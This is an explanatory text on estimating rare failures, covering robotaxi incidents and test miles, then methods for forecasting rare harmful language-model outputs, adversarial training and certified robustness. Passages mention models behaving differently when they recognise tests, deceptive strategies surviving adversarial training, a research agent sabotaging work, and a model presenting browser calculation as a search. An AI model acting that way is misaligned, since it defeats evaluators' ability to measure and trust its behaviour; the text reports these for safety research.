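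Now suppose that a power cut makes every car ask for help after each ten minutes of driving. Without any waiting, the fleet would send 1,000/(10 + 1), or about 91, requests a minute. The assistants can still answer only 20, so a queue forms, and it grows until there are few enough moving cars to send only 20 new requests a minute. Let N be the number of cars, X the number of answers per minute, Z the driving time between requests and R the time a car stands still for each request. Then

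N = X·(Z + R), so 1,000 = 20·(10 + R) and R = 40 minutes.

At any moment, 20 × 40 = 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still, compared with about eight on an ordinary day. The queue nearly reaches this length within half an hour.

The company could avoid the queue by having 91 assistants on duty, or by designing the cars to drive for at least 49 minutes between requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests, and began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That shortens the queue but removes a check in unusual conditions, and whether this is safe depends on how often the assistants would have corrected the car.

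Even a well-staffed service may answer requests in the wrong order. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars may have to move first. This is difficult if the remote staff treat each car separately. An earthquake could be worse, because it might also damage roads and the network carrying the requests. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

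### What test miles can show

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. Their benchmark, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the distance without a death that would show a lower rate with 95% confidence is

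n = −ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. All the companies with test permits in California together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that pace, they would need about 30 years to cover the same distance.

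Large fleets cover the distance much faster. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, 250 days a year. They would cover 275 million miles in just over five months. But these cars would already be on public roads, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what companies can demonstrate before release. The software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, in an exchange with Jones (2025) in the same discussion, points out that the calculation also assumes the cars and their use stay the same. Companies change their software often, and an update could introduce a new fault.

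Cruise's experience shows that driverless cars can have a good safety record despite a serious fault. The crash was the company's first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the faulty collision response could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions occur independently, the chance of seeing none in five million miles is between 61% (e^(−0.5)) and 95% (e^(−0.05)).

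By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles fully autonomously, and the company said that its record showed improved road safety. Even with no deaths, that distance would only put the upper limit on the death rate at three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the benchmark for human drivers. Injuries are much more common. Human drivers in the United States cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the distance is long enough to reveal a large difference in injury rates if the roads and the reporting are comparable.

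However, a low injury rate is an average over all conditions, so it would be weak evidence of how driverless cars perform during a power cut. The three events in this section also do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

### Limiting where and when cars drive

Developers can also keep a car away from situations it may not handle. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which they intend it to drive, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. In California, companies need the state's approval for this domain, and the state approved an expansion in November 2025, according to a Waymo filing.

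Operating limits on driverless cars help only if they exclude the dangerous situation. Uber restricted its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and most weather except heavy rain and snow, and the fatal crash happened within all of these limits. The limits also have to be enforceable. Uber's software could check whether a car was on a mapped route, but the operator was responsible for following the weather limits.

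A driverless car can recognise that it has left its permitted conditions and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road that might have been impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A recall followed, and in May the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. A day later, it paused freeway service in several cities while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones (SFist, 2026).

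Waymo issued a recall in June after its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

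California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It then issued two recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

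A car can obey a ban on freeways with a map, whereas a ban on entering closed lanes would require it to recognise them, which the cars had failed to do. The freeway ban is crude, though, because it also rules out all the freeway driving that the company's cars do well.

Regulators are also examining whether a software fix stopped Waymo's cars from driving past stopped school buses. Waymo had deployed the fix by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The problem continued after the fix, but the fix may still have had some effect, since the cars may have driven many more miles after it than before.

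### Collecting and simulating rare scenes

Companies can prepare for rare events by searching their recordings for unusual scenes or by simulating scenes that no car has recorded. Finding unusual scenes depends partly on someone noticing them. Uber's test cars at first carried a second person, who marked unusual events on a laptop. In late 2017 the company gave this task to the operator at the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars.

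After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and brake without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with the newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was the minimum the changes had to achieve, because the engineers knew which event they were correcting. The NTSB also cites a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model, with its emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

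Simulators can also run many variations of one event, with different speeds and positions, to estimate how likely a car is to fail in such an event. Estimating how often such events happen requires driving records or other data. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing its records and running simulations before it estimated how often its fault could recur.

Engineers must think of an event before they can simulate it, though. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Engineers also have to simulate the right parts of the system. A simulator that gave the software the pedestrian's true position would have missed Cruise's fault, which arose because the sensors could detect only a leg. One that tested a single car would have missed Waymo's backlog, which would appear only if engineers simulated the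 fleet, the streets and the remote staff together.

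## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Developers of language models also need to know before a release how often a failure will occur in use. A popular model may answer billions of requests a day, and by the rule of three, a few thousand test answers without a failure are weak evidence about failures that occur once in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that get more information from each test than whether the model passed or failed.

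A failure can depend on chance both in which request a user sends and in how the model answers it. Models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same request can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Some methods estimate how often users send requests that lead to failures, some estimate how often a given request gets a failing answer, and some combine the two.

### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

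Importance sampling draws test inputs from a source in which failures are common, then corrects for the fact that this source is not the real one. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the distribution of interest and s(x) its probability in the source used for sampling. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

failure rate = E[(p(x)/s(x))·F(x)], for x drawn from s.

The ratio p/s corrects for the difference between the sampling source and reality, as the density ratio does for covariate shift. A failure that is 1,000 times as common in the sampling source as in reality gets a weight of 1/1,000.

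Suppose a model fails whenever a request is in Welsh and also contains a table. One request in 1,000 is in Welsh, one in 1,000 contains a table, and the two are independent, so the failure rate is one in a million. A thousand ordinary requests have a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. Now write test requests in which each feature has a probability of one half. A quarter of them have both, so about 250 of 1,000 tests fail. Each failure gets the weight 0.000001/0.25 = 0.000004, and the estimate is

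250 × 0.000004 / 1,000 = 0.000001,

with a standard error of about 5%. Ordinary sampling would need some 333 million requests to be as precise.

The method needs a sampling source that covers all the ways the model can fail. Suppose the model also fails, for an unrelated reason, on two in a million requests, and that these requests are not in Welsh and contain no table. The true failure rate is then three in a million. But the new source makes such requests rarer, and 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss these failures. The estimate stays at one in a million, a third of the true rate, and its calculated margin of error does not account for the missed failures.

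### Rare words from small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods where they could find the right answer. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model took a string of random tokens as input and output the token with the highest score, so only the input was random. The strings came from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and the researchers drew each token in a string independently.

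A model "failed" when it output one particular token. The researchers chose up to 256 of these target tokens for each model and source, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) strings. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

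They tried two forms of importance sampling. One calculates how much each possible token would raise the target's score and samples the helpful tokens more often, treating every position in the string separately. The other takes a random walk through strings, changing one token at a time and favouring strings with a high target score. The random walk can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

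Both forms have to find strings that trigger the target, but activation extrapolation does not. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary strings, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The main version splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they vary independently. It can then combine the first part from any string with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

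For example, suppose the target needs an extreme value of both parts, and each is extreme in one string out of 10,000. Under independence, both are extreme in one string out of 100 million. The real samples will very probably contain no such string, but they contain about 6.6 extreme values of each part. Pairing these gives about 43 extreme combinations among the 4.3 billion, which is the correct rate of one in 100 million. If the two extremes tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low, and more samples won't correct it. Wu and Hilton found that with a larger budget this method improved for a while and then levelled off below importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting its performance.

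The table shows the typical factor by which the estimates were off, converted from their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A value of 5 means the estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve fitted to the score gap | 11.1 | 12.4 |
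| Extrapolation from recombined activity | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best. The random walk overtook the simpler form on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, so the researchers adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have. Even with this adjustment, the best estimates were typically off by a factor of four or five.

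Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because finding an input that causes a rare output can be infeasible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function's outputs as random immediately gives the probability of that output.

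They also acknowledge that their single-word targets are unrealistic. A developer worried about one word could block it, and the failures that matter tend to involve long answers or a series of actions.

### The cost of guessing too low

An estimate that is ten times too high may delay a release or waste an auditor's time, whereas one that is ten times too low may let a dangerous model out. Wu and Hilton's main scoring rule reflects this difference. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the penalty is

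p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 when an estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 when it is ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so the researchers had to adjust their outputs first.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse it is to guess too low:

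penalty = ∫ |t − p|·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken between p̂ and p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite. If ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalises a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally, and α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's rule. Reporting an honest best estimate minimises the expected penalty for any α.

The ranking of methods on Wu and Hilton's test depended on α. Parulekar and Liu added a method that samples the model's internal activity in stages. It starts from typical activity, keeps the samples closest to producing the target, varies those, and repeats. It then multiplies the shares of samples that pass each stage to estimate the final probability. With α = 1.5, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activity on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombined activity did better than the new method because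 it tends to overestimate, which avoids the heavy penalties for underestimating.

Importance sampling looked weaker in this comparison than in the original study because the estimates were not adjusted with true probabilities, and the searches often found nothing for the rarest tokens. Without that adjustment, a developer using these searches would sometimes conclude that a real failure had probability zero.

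The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion strings, which gives the count a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu caution that their sampler may reach patterns of activity that no real text would produce, and they present its results as diagnostic evidence rather than certification.

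### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate failures in full-sized models. They start from the fact that a safe answer reveals little about the risk of an unsafe one, whereas the probability of an unsafe answer can be measured. Two queries may both get a refusal in a test, although one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

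They measure this probability, p, for each query in a small test set and look at how its highest values grow as the set gets larger. The steps are:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, to forecast the worst of n queries.

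Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, justifies the straight line for many kinds of distribution, provided the scores are far enough into the tail.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.000045 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.0067. Then −ln p is 10 for the first and 5 for the second, so a tenfold increase in queries halves it. If the pattern continues, −ln p will be 2.5 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.25 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 8% and 29%. We would therefore forecast that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that fails more than a quarter of the time, even though no query in the test of 1,000 fails as much as 1% of the time.

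Jones and colleagues tried this on 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each topic, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information. In most experiments, a failure meant producing one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that sentence's probability takes little computation. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the result for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

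The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Its average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Some error is unavoidable, since the worst of 90,000 queries depends partly on chance. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low more often, 72% of the time.

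In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

A deployment can also be risky when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk using 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

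The line can only continue a trend that is present in the test set. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works and has nothing in common with the other queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including it, and if it doesn't, the ten highest scores won't reflect the trick. A deployment of 90,000 queries would probably include it. The researchers' forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

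### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Measuring the probability of a harmful answer to each query requires a lot of computation if the answer can take many forms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much checking a single answer per query can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they compared the model's single most likely answer, chosen word by word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

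| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends partly on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers about 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. But even if false alarms produced all of Olmo's 17.9%, the judge would be wrongly flagging only about one answer in 50,000. If its error rate is similar for all five models, false alarms could not account for most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

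To avoid sampling 10,000 answers each time, the researchers apply importance sampling to the answers. The sampling source is a deliberately less safe version of the model:

1. Record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the two averages.
2. Add a multiple of this difference to the model's activity as it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely.
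3. Keep the altered model close to the original, either by mixing the two models' word probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few words.
4. Choose the strength of these settings on a tenth of the requests.
5. Sample answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

If the altered model writes a certain harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original, that answer gets a weight of 1/10,000. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight across the altered model's answers estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer.

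The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The researchers could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to innocent questions. It needs access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

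Direct sampling can check the estimates only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000, because the reference for each request was 10,000 sampled answers. The researchers left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful. Some of their estimates are far lower, down to one in 200 billion, and direct counts can't confirm them. These estimates would be too low if the original model has a way of giving harmful answers that the altered model seldom uses, as with the second kind of failure in the Welsh example.

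Small changes in a request's wording greatly changed the estimates, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. This was the highest estimate among the 25 versions, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

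Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the risk of the worst query among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and a random split can put versions of the same request in both.

### Replaying past conversations

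Models and researchers wrote the queries in all these experiments, so a developer still needs to know how often real users send anything like them. OpenAI's answer is to reuse real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove identifying information.
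2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use this rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, count again in real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers replayed material from some conversations and used others to check the forecasts. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about using a tool. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, although they revised them after the release to include an improvement to the simulation. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

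OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts known to be difficult, got 7 of the 13 right. With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64% to nearly 100%, assuming the cases are independent. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes of at least a factor of 1.5 84% of the time.

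The simulation's average score was no better than that of a much simpler forecast, which was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases, but a developer can't tell in advance which rates will change that much.

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied in accuracy. The previous model made false statements about tools 65 times per 100,000 answers. The simulation forecast a rise to 198, and the actual rate was 207. The previous model also engaged in "calculator hacking", using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, 11 times per 100,000 answers. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2.

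To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so that the users' messages came from the right period. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was the software that generated the answers, which they have since changed.

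Tools are harder to reproduce, because their results depend on files and websites that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being studied. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

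Realistic conversations also help because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests.

The simulation estimates failure rates by counting, so it can't measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, which would combine the replay with importance sampling. The same automated graders count misbehaviour before and after the release, so a forecast can match the measured outcome even if the graders miss the same failures both times.

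### How much the choice of inputs matters

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the same models show the same behaviour when prompts come from different sources. They studied answers of 20,000 tokens or more and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly, both of which waste computing power. Their prompts are strings of 40 tokens, generated from random numbers using another model's vocabulary. This makes the prompt distribution exact and reproducible, but the prompts look nothing like ordinary requests.

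They approach the rare event in stages, as Parulekar and Liu do, but need only the model's answers. With OLMo-3-7B and prompts built from its own vocabulary, the longest tenth of 1,000 answers had at least 479 tokens. The researchers varied the prompts behind those answers and kept only variants that also reached 479 tokens. The longest tenth of this second group had at least 992 tokens. In a third group, built in the same way from prompts that reached 992, 38.5% of the answers ran to 20,000. The estimate is therefore

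0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.00385,

or about one prompt in 260, from 2,800 answers in all. In the four settings where the researchers compared the method with direct sampling, the average estimates agreed. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

Some results depended heavily on the source of the prompts. Nemotron-Nano-9B produced an overlong answer to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Both figures are valid because they are rates under different distributions of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that their estimates are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not show how common the behaviour is in real use.

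Williams and colleagues ran a milder version of this comparison. When they replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts' average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Old conversations with real users were thus still informative, at least for the fairly common kinds of misbehaviour the study tracked.

### Events outside the assumed distribution

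The methods make different assumptions about the inputs a model will meet:

| Study | Assumed inputs | Extent of the check against direct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Strings of independently drawn tokens | Probabilities down to one in a billion |
| Jones and colleagues | Future queries from the same source as the test queries | Worst of up to 90,000 queries |
| Angell and colleagues | A fixed list of requests, or rewordings of it | Probabilities of about one in 10,000 |
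| Williams and colleagues | Conversations like those with the previous model | Rates in up to about 700,000 real conversations |
| Eshra and colleagues | Random prompts built from another model's vocabulary | Four settings |

None of these methods can account for an input E that the assumed distribution P never produces. Samples from P, like a held-out test, will not include E. A curve fitted to the answers or internal activity on those samples is the same whether or not the model fails on E. Importance sampling might find E during its search, but the weight p(E)/s(E) is zero, so the failure adds nothing to the estimate.

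Even a small share of such inputs can account for most failures. Suppose a method correctly estimates a failure rate of one in a million under P, but one request in 1,000 is of a new kind on which the model fails 1% of the time. The new requests add ten failures per million requests, so the true rate is about 11 times the estimate.

Wu and Hilton mention a possible remedy for models that might behave well only during testing. An evaluator could define a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. "Catastrophic" would have to be defined so strictly that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident. But such a wide distribution makes each input extremely improbable. If every token in a 20-token prompt is equally likely to be any of 50,000, each prompt has a probability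 of about 10⁻⁹⁴, whereas the smallest probability in the experiments was 10⁻⁹. A failure that many prompts trigger would be more probable, but the estimate still wouldn't measure how often the model fails in actual use.

Williams and colleagues recommend using the most recent conversations, which keeps the assumed distribution closer to the real one. But past conversations don't show how people will use something new. For example, if a release gives a model access to a tool for the first time, the old conversations contain no requests that depend on that tool.

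## Training and proving for the worst case

Rare failures matter more when a single wrong output can do more harm. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In that case, only the model's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Sorting spam is usually low-stakes. In a high-stakes situation, one failure may be too many, so developers have to prevent failures on inputs the model has not yet received. They can search for inputs that cause failures and train on them, or try to prove that the model cannot fail.

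### When average behaviour is enough

Christiano makes the low-stakes condition precise. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, compared with the best alternative. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on the result of one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, within a constant times

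ρk√T.

If the constant is 1, ρ = £1 and k = 100, the total loss after a million decisions is at most £100,000, or 10p per decision. After 100 million decisions it is at most £1 million, or 1p per decision. The model may do badly whenever a new kind of input appears, but retraining then adds the examples that the original data lacked. The bound is useless if ρk is comparable to everything at stake, because the damage is done before retraining can help.

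Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form for simple, bowl-shaped loss functions. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof. Low-stakes decisions can also add up to a disaster over thousands of small steps if people can't understand what the system is doing.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the distinction to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, and its developers reset the datacentre after each run of perhaps 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging the research would take some number of bad actions, Z, and that continual training could keep the share of bad actions below a bound ε.

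Suppose that ε is one in 10,000 and a run consists of 10,000 actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million, but the chance of at least one is 63%. This error rate is therefore low enough if Z is 10 but far too high if Z is 1. If an agent wanted to cause harm, its bad actions might not be independent. Buhl and colleagues also cautiously assume that every error has the worst possible effect. They think the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

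### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to train a language system for very high reliability (*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). The system took three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. One model proposed the sentence, and a classifier estimated the probability that it was injurious. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. An injurious sentence that passed the classifier counted as a "catastrophe".

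Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model does badly and then training on them. The researchers did this in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious examples to which the classifier gave a probability below 5%.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

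After each round, people labelled the new examples and the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. To make the comparison fair, they removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so every classifier had 166,210. They then compared the original classifier with the final one:

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious examples missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
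| Average time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The ordinary test contained 100,033 examples, of which 2.4% were injurious. The original classifier missed injurious examples amounting to only 0.002% of the total, so it had already cut injuries more than a thousandfold. It did this by rejecting any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%, which also discarded about a quarter of harmless examples. These false alarms did little damage because the system could try again, and human raters liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. Such a strict threshold would not suit a system that has to give one particular right answer, because it would reject that answer too often.

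Because the test found only two misses, the 95% confidence interval for the share of injuries missed runs from 0.01% to 0.3%. The test was therefore too small to show whether adversarial training had halved the ordinary failure rate or left it unchanged. The search times are clearer evidence that the classifier became harder to fool, at least for contractors using similar methods, though a determined attacker could easily spend 26 minutes searching.

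### Why the filter fell short

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, was more critical. The team had hoped to build a system that never, as far as they could tell, described an injury, and said they had fallen well short. They regretted that their first announcement had sounded too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, below the threshold.

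The team suggested several reasons. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the example injurious, so most of the examples were borderline and the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. They also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make it more cautious on similar attacks but no safer on other inputs.

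Some failures may have happened because a small model misunderstood the story, so Redwood Research proposed studying tasks in which causing a catastrophe requires skill. A model could then avoid catastrophe by not using that skill. Redwood did not consider the experiment proof that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have improved the result.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program to do the searching throughout training in their grid worlds, with more success. But the program had a simulator and could calculate the reward on every level, whereas Ziegler and colleagues needed people to judge each sentence. A developer might also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure, which would not require finding a failing input first.

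A model that behaves well only under certain conditions is a harder case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive strategies survived adversarial training. If nobody finds the condition that triggers the bad behaviour, training has no failure to correct. If failures then take longer to find, it may be only because the remaining ones are better hidden.

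### What randomised smoothing proves

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. They note that stronger attacks had defeated most earlier defences that lacked such a proof.

Their method turns any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. To classify an image x, it makes many copies, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs f on each copy. The answer g(x) is the class that f returns most often. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of that class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

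R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

For example, take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05. The inverse normal function gives Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73.

An attacker could change 100 pixel values by 18 steps each, on the usual scale of 255, without changing the answer.

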